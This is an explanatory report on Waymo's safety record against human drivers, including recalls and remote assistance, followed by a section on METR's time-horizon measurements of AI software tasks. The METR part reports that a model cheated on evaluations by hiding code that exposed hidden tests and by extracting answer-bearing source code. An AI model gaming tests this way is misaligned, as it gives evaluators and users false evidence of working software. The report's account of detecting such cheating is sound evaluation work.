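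*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, applies the same method to fewer miles, 56.7 million to January 2025. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than for human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Serious-injury crashes were also significantly less frequent, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

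### An outside check

The best independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human total. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead removed from Waymo's total the crashes that a person would not have reported.

Three researchers read the written account of every crash in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Two of the three had to agree. After they removed duplicates, non-crashes and crashes under manual control, 736 crashes from several companies remained. They judged that a person would or might have reported 159 of these. Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel accounted for 64.

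Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of this kind than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study does not rely on Waymo's method, but its mileage and crash descriptions come from the company.

Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, an 81% reduction that almost matches Waymo's own 82%. Both rates are about 40% of Waymo's figures of 0.67 and 3.77, so the ratio between them barely changes. But the close match is partly luck, because the two methods give different results within each city.

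| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Human benchmark, Waymo | Reduction, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 75% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 78% | 65% |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | no Waymo injury crashes | 84% |
| All areas studied | 1.49 | 3.77 | 81% | 82% |

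In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the human rates. Dividing 1.33 and 1.73 by 0.68 gives 1.96 and 2.54, very close to Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco, the same calculation gives only 1.9, far short of 6.71. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city and Waymo weights its benchmark to match. Waymo's choice is better in principle, but it makes the company's 90% figure for San Francisco depend heavily on the weighting.

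Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco when Teoh and colleagues counted all reportable crashes, not just those with injuries. The mismatch in areas helps explain this, and gaps in police records may too. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes around San Francisco are never recorded. California also asks drivers to report damage only from $1,000, compared with $300 in Arizona.

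In Austin, Waymo had two reportable crashes in about half a million miles, too few for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the data are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

The injury figure is more reliable but is also based on few cases. Waymo had 14 crashes with a known injury and seven more where it was unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt. If all seven involved injuries, the reduction would fall from 81% to 72%.

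### Why deaths are harder to judge

People cause so few deaths per mile that even a fleet with hundreds of millions of miles has little to compare. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

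$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 271.3 million miles, this upper bound is 1.11 per 100 million miles. NHTSA (2026) estimates the US death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. For 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the first half. So on this measure, even a fleet with no deaths could not yet have shown that it was safer than human drivers.

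Waymo's cars have in fact been in fatal crashes. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three up to late August 2026 and describes how each happened:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was standing in traffic. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* adds that it had stopped at a red light when a speeding SUV ran into the cars behind it.
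- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. Another car then struck him.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown into the side of an empty Waymo.

None of the three fatal crashes appears to have been Waymo's fault. The Dallas crash happened after June and in a city that Waymo's mileage table does not cover, which leaves two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The best estimate is therefore 0.74 per 100 million miles. The upper bound rises from 3/n for no fatal crashes to 6.3/n for two, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is twice the national death rate.

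But the national rate is the wrong comparison because it counts deaths on every kind of road, while the Waymo figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles. Teoh and colleagues report data that allow a closer comparison. In Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate, Waymo's cars would have been in six fatal crashes instead of two. Two or fewer would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

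Waymo would meet it by driving another 14 million miles in the same cities without a fatal crash, which would take less than a month at its recent pace. If the Dallas crash also counts, the fleet would need about 350 million miles in total.

Even then, 2.2 is probably too high a benchmark for the streets Waymo uses. Nearly half of its crashes in the study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and people are much less likely to die at low speeds. Counting only the deaths that a car caused would put Waymo back at zero, with an upper bound of 1.11, but it would also lower the human benchmark. If human drivers caused half of the fatal crashes they were in, that benchmark would be 1.1, again about the same as Waymo's upper bound.

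The 95% drop in serious injuries doesn't establish whether deaths have fallen too. The serious-injury category includes deaths, and two of Waymo's roughly three cases are presumably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. Among human drivers, only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. With so few Waymo cases, the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

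Waymo does not analyze deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles. It cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such a simulation shows how the software handles human mistakes but can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

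### Is the human benchmark too easy?

Waymo's benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and there is no separate crash rate for careful ones. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer crashes than this average does not make a car "safe".

The size of Waymo's lead limits how much this can matter. To match Waymo overall, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. That rate includes crashes in which someone else hits them, and being sober does little to prevent being rear-ended at a red light. In Los Angeles, where Waymo's lead is 65%, a careful driver would need about a third of the average rate, which seems more plausible.

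Comparisons with an ideal driver in a single crash have a different weakness, because they cover only what happens after the hazard appears. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the company calculated that a human in the same situation would have hit the child at 14 mph. That calculation doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph past a school at drop-off time. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has opened an inquiry.

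Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars protect people better. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested whether this explains Waymo's lead, using insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the figures were 86% and 90%. Newer vehicles therefore explain very little of the lead, although human-driven cars sold since 2021 might do a little better.

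Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had involved injuries as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, which is still about 60% below the human rate. Waymo's case is also supported by its 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

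### Crashes that the count can miss

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes involving its driverless cars between August 2025 and March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone hit it from a different direction. Only a handful looked like possible mistakes by Waymo, and most of those involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

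In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane just past the entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers leaves out this crash because nothing touched the Waymo car.

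Police records also leave out human-driven vehicles that nothing touched, so the comparison applies the same rule to both. But if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, they could cause crashes that neither count would include, and nobody has measured how often such crashes happen.

The accounts that the reporter read were also Waymo's own. Police reports are somewhat less favorable to the company. Boing Boing (2025) quotes an investigation by the broadcaster AZ Family into 71 Arizona crashes with police reports. Officers found Waymo not at fault in 87% of them and blamed it in 13%, or about nine crashes.

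### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

This evidence doesn't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. American operators must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, as IIHS explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along the road after another vehicle had thrown her into its path, and the programme later shut down.

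Understanding AI reviewed the other companies' reports for roughly the same seven months and found that Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none since August. Without mileage figures, it is unclear whether that reflects a good safety record or a small fleet. Tesla also redacts nearly all the important details, including the description of what happened. Its Austin service stops at 11 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times, so it avoids some of the most dangerous hours.

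Amazon's Zoox reported five injury crashes, some with a test driver on board. Its descriptions are fuller than Tesla's, but they are the company's version of events. In one case, a driver said the Zoox had hit his hand, and the company said its video showed no contact.

Chinese operators' cars have driven many miles without a driver, but neither the operators nor the Chinese government publish crash data for them. Apollo Go, the largest of these operators to give a mileage figure, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. In April its cars suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that Chinese censors remove the public's posts about crashes, so the small number of known crashes in China is not evidence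 that the cars are safe.

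## Where do driverless cars still depend on people?

Waymo recorded its low crash rates on streets it chose. Its cars run there with nobody at the wheel, but people still advise them remotely, retrieve them when they get stuck, and decide on which roads and in what weather they may drive. Nearly all of the United States lies outside these areas, and there a person has to drive.

### Levels 2 to 5

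SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. The levels describe how much of the job a person still has to do, not how well the car drives.

- **Level 2:** The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and take over whenever necessary. Tesla sells private owners a system of this kind, Full Self-Driving (Supervised).
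- **Level 3:** The car drives itself in set conditions, such as slow freeway traffic. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.
- **Level 4:** The car needs no driver inside its operating area, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Waymo's taxis are at this level.
- **Level 5:** The car can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a competent person could. Nobody has built one.

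A car with a higher level of automation can be limited to fewer roads. Tesla owners can use their Level 2 system on most American roads because a driver is there to catch its mistakes. A Level 4 Waymo has no driver to do this, so the company runs it only where it has tested the software.

A driverless car can have a lower crash rate than human drivers and still drive in far fewer places and conditions, because the rate counts only the miles a car drives. If Waymo suspends service during a storm, its cars add neither crashes nor miles, so its crash rate doesn't change. People still drive through the storm, and any crashes they have count toward the human rate.

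Driverless cars can also be limited to certain hours. The Los Angeles Times reports that when Elon Musk was asked why Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin couldn't run later than 11 p.m., he replied that the company was working on not running over pets, which are hard to see at night.

### From a Phoenix suburb to 14 cities

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the self-driving car project that later becomes Waymo |
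| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| 2022 | Cruise and Waymo begin driverless rides in San Francisco |
| 2023 | Waymo begins driverless rides in Los Angeles, for invited riders |
| 2025 | Waymo opens in Austin and Atlanta through Uber's app; Tesla starts its Austin service in June; Waymo opens freeways to riders in November |
| September 2026 | Waymo opens in Denver, San Diego and Tampa |
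| November 2026 | Waymo stops driving on freeways |

Waymo took eleven years to carry its first public passengers without a driver, but has recently expanded much faster. It served six cities in February 2026. By September it served 14, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. All 14 are in the United States, where Waymo also serves several airports, including those in Phoenix, San Jose and San Francisco. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that the company added nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets in October. Other companies run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities and, since November 2025, in Abu Dhabi.

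Waymo's recall filings of November 2026, the newest source for the size of its fleet, cover 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes this to be the whole fleet. Waymo's latest national figure for rides, "over half a million trips every week", dates from May. California's regulator has more recent data, but only for that state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week.

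These figures allow a rough national estimate. Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put somewhat more than half of the cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave a little over 600,000 rides a week nationwide in September.

There is no reliable figure for the share of American driving that takes place inside these operating areas, but their land area is easier to estimate. Bloomberg's figures for 12 of the 14 cities add up to about 1,500 square miles, and the October expansion brings the total to roughly 1,750, or about 0.05% of the country's land.

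The share of driving must be much larger, because the areas are densely populated. At 5,000 people per square mile, a density between those of Phoenix and Los Angeles, they would hold nearly 9 million people, or 2% to 3% of the US population. If those people drive about as much as other Americans, the areas might contain a similar share of the nation's driving. This is only a guess that ignores trips across the boundary, and it is probably too high while freeways are off limits, because freeways carry about a third of American traffic.

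In February 2026, Waymo's cars were driving themselves a little over 4 million miles a week. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share was about one mile in every 16,000.

### What a remote assistant does

When the software in a driverless car cannot determine what to do, it can send a question to a person in an office. The industry calls this remote assistance. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they use it. Most gave much the same answer as Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Aurora's staff can offer advice, but the lorry's software acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

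Waymo's reply to the senator gives the most detail on how a request works:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation. Its software sends a request if more context might help, even when it could confidently carry on.
2. The request goes to a free agent with the right training. Agents do not watch particular cars, so nobody is looking out for trouble before the request arrives.
3. The software goes on driving the car and usually settles the question before the agent answers.
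4. If it has not, the agent's answer arrives within seconds of the request. Some tasks are simple, such as checking whether a car is empty. In others, the agent draws a path around an obstacle.
5. The software compares the suggestion with what the sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path.

Waymo's agents cannot steer or brake, and they are not there to prevent collisions. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a safe place to pull over. Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a fast lane. As of February, the company had used it only in training.

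Tesla lets its staff do more. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. In its reply, Tesla describes this as a way to move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of the seven companies would tell the senator how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret but said that requests per mile have fallen. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars.

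Seventy people could not be secretly driving that many cars, but they could still be helping often. Four million miles a week is about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle one every three miles. The true rate is presumably much lower, since agents must have slack for busy periods. Outsiders can't check it.

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Messages take about 250 milliseconds to travel between the car and these agents, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research has limited relevance to Waymo because its agents don't drive, and the delay adds little to the several seconds they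 need to answer.

Wrong advice is a more serious concern. The companies all assured the senator that their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion. But federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. Software can easily reject a path that runs into a cyclist, but if it has asked for help because it cannot interpret the scene, it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

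Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day can also be far too low when many cars need help at once. During the San Francisco power cuts of December 2025, Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff first. With lights out across the city, the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

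### What the recalls reveal

American regulators treat a safety defect in driving software as grounds for a recall. Waymo's cars rarely have to go to a garage for one, because the company owns them all and can send out new software. Its recalls are the best public record of what the cars get wrong.

| Recall | Cars | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,212 | Minor crashes with obstacles in the road | Software update |
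| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update, but violations continued |
| Spring 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into flooded roads | Tighter weather limits while Waymo worked on a full fix |
| June 2026 | Thousands | Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway service paused until summer |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway service stopped, no fix yet |
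| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, but Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company finished updating its software on 17 November 2025, and the formal recall followed in December. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the violations continued. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026, and most of the incidents it is examining happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

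In the flooding cases, the software could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down, but then drive into it anyway. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo into a creek in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, and that crews took four days to recover it. Another empty car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April. Waymo suspended its San Antonio service and restricted where its cars could go during intense rain.

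Construction zones have twice led Waymo to stop freeway trips. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that closed the entrance ramps. The company paused freeway trips and resumed them in the summer. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents. One Waymo also pulled onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California then banned the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide a few days later.

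No one was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo's cars still run on city streets. But Waymo's low crash rates don't address California's concern because they exclude freeways.

The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed a police officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A person would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

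Most of these cases belong to the long tail of rare situations in which something temporary, such as a flood, a row of cones or an officer's hand signals, overrides the usual rules of the road. The mistakes can also cause trouble without a crash. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) describes how a Waymo the reporter had ordered in Los Angeles got in the way of construction workers trying to move a large truck through an intersection.

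The recalls show that Waymo can't yet rely on its software in these situations. They don't prove that its cars handle them worse than people do, because people also pass school buses and drive into floods, and there are no matching figures for how often they do so per mile. Waymo's immediate response to floods and closed freeway lanes was to shrink its operating area, which lowers the risk but widens the gap between where its cars can drive and where people can.

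Driverless cars are still largely untested in snow. Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, its first city with regular heavy snow, only in September 2026. The company's new taxi, the Ojai, is better equipped for snowy roads, but its rollout begins in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo's crash comparison does not yet include Denver.

### Why disengagements are a poor measure

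Disengagements, when the person at the wheel takes over or the system hands back control, are the usual measure of how much an automated car depends on that person. California requires companies that test automated cars with a safety driver to report disengagements every year. Miles driven per disengagement is a simple but misleading score.

Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement in California for 2022, more than five times Waymo's figure of about 17,000, but a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash the following year. Disengagement figures are hard to compare because some safety drivers take over more readily than others, and companies test on different roads and use their own judgement about which takeovers to report.

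This problem is worse for Tesla's supervised system, because its customers decide when to use it. Much of the public data comes from volunteer owners who choose their own roads and record their drives on a community website. Suppose, for illustration, that the software needs help once every 20 miles in cities and once every 500 miles on freeways. An owner who does half of their driving in cities will record a disengagement about every 38 miles, while one who does a fifth of their driving in cities will record one about every 86 miles with the same software.

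The owners' choices can also distort the trend over time. If they learn to switch the system off before a difficult junction, the score improves even though the software has not. They may try harder roads once the software gets better, which can lower the score.

A tester who chooses the routes in advance avoids some of this bias. In 2024 the testing firm AMCI drove Teslas for about 1,000 miles on a mix of city streets, country roads and freeways in Southern California, and its drivers had to intervene about once every 13 miles. Tesla has replaced that software several times since, so the figure is weak evidence of how its current cars perform. But it shows why a system that can handle most of a journey may still be far from completing one with nobody at the wheel.

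Waymo's passengers choose their destinations and travel with no driver to take over, so the company can't exclude difficult junctions within its operating area. For these cars, the nearest equivalent of a disengagement is a request for remote assistance that a person has to answer. All seven companies refused to give the senator the number of these requests.

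## How long a software task can AI complete on its own?

In early 2026, the best AI models had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person twelve hours. In 2023, they had the same chance on a task that takes about four minutes. For an 80% chance of success, one leading model in early 2026 was limited to tasks of little more than an hour. These figures come from self-contained tasks that a program can score, and the task lengths are based on the times of people who were new to the particular work. Models released since then are too capable for the test to measure well.

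### From human hours to a horizon

METR based its early 2026 time horizons on 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow worker affects less than an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A task must also be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at once. An example of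 a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

Each model then attempts every task six times, working through a program that lets it run commands and read the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Take an invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6:

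| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

For the invented model, this comes to about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 26 models. The result was close to METR's straight line, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described earlier. Their version also better predicted results left out of the fitting.

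### From four minutes to twelve hours

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
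| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 edition. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder.

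In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too steep. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat, and for a model that solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. According to METR's note, the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.5, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later value of 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The correction is small compared with the intervals, and the model's earlier and later values are both well above GPT-4's.

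The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks. METR calculated it for an older set of 170 tasks and for the current set of 228. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at the newer rate.

| Models included | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
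| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two figures for 2019 match partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. From 2023 onwards, the new tasks alone made progress look faster, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The often-quoted "four months" is close to the 131-day figure, which has an interval of 107 to 161 days.

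The 89-day figure is more doubtful than the others. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 had reached about 40 minutes by December. That is three doublings in seven months, and nearly all of the increase falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may therefore come from how the horizon is measured. But the flat stretch ends at 30 minutes, so it can't explain the later rise from one hour to twelve.

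### What the 80% horizon means for a user

METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. About half of the tasks handed over at the 50% horizon would need to be redone. At the 80% horizon, it would be one in five, which is still a lot if customers are the first to notice the failures.

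The 80% figure is also more reliable for recent models, because METR has many tasks that take around an hour and very few that take twelve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% figure is ten times the 80% figure, a larger ratio than the four to six that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025. This could mean newer models are more uneven, or only that the 50% figure is less certain.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon far more. If the invented model's curve still held at 99% reliability, its horizon at that level would be about 18 seconds. A logistic curve fitted mostly to longer tasks is a poor guide to so short a horizon, but the calculation helps explain why a model with a horizon of many hours can still make mistakes on small jobs.

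Retrying a failed task often doesn't help, even when a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the tasks that had mixed results but wastes money on those GPT-5 can't do.

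### A baseline of newcomers

METR timed skilled people who were new to each problem, and it compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. It says its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need.

This makes AI look better against a project's regular developers than it is. If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on every task, Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. But that ratio comes from a handful of repairs, and it is probably smaller for tasks that need little background, such as writing a new program from a clear description.

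The comparison is fairer when the human is a newcomer, because the AI also starts without the background. A company could take METR's hours more or less at face value when deciding whether to hire a freelancer for a one-off job, but not when its own team already knows the code.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. The people who failed would often have needed longer than those who succeeded, so excluding them shortens the estimated task lengths and lowers the horizon. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would have to be very large to cancel a factor of five.

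The choice of people affects the trend less than it affects the length of the horizon. If newcomers always took eight times as long as regular developers, every horizon would be eight times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if that factor changed with task length. It may well change, because background knowledge probably saves a larger share of the time on a month's project than on an hour's repair. In that case, the horizon measured in regular developers' time has been growing more slowly than in METR's chart.

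### Why the scale has run out

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could limit the upper end of the estimate. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. With so few tasks, a model that solved four of the five could have a true success rate anywhere between 28% and 99%. The curve also uses the shorter tasks, but a strong model passes nearly all of them, so they give only a rough idea of where the curve might cross 50%.

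The data on human completion times are just as limited. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, so the twelve-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on estimates of how long a person would take. Paying several professionals to spend days on one task is expensive, and some of them will fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

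Cheating then made the measurement even harder. METR (2026) began to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of its prompts may affect how often models cheat.

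The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts, as Metavert sets out:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | about 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, which is about four and a half doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

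Each treatment of cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure ignores the tasks that the model could have solved honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating would be fair if the model cheated equally on easy and hard tasks, but if it cheats mainly when stuck, this removes its failures. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding loopholes. For someone who wants working software, the lowest figure is the most useful, since a program that passes the tests without working is useless to them. The Decoder reports that METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other leading models.

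### SWE-bench and its faulty answer key

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for repairing real code, has run into similar trouble. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and the problem report and must write a repair. The benchmark runs the project's own tests to check the repair. Tests that failed because of the fault must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

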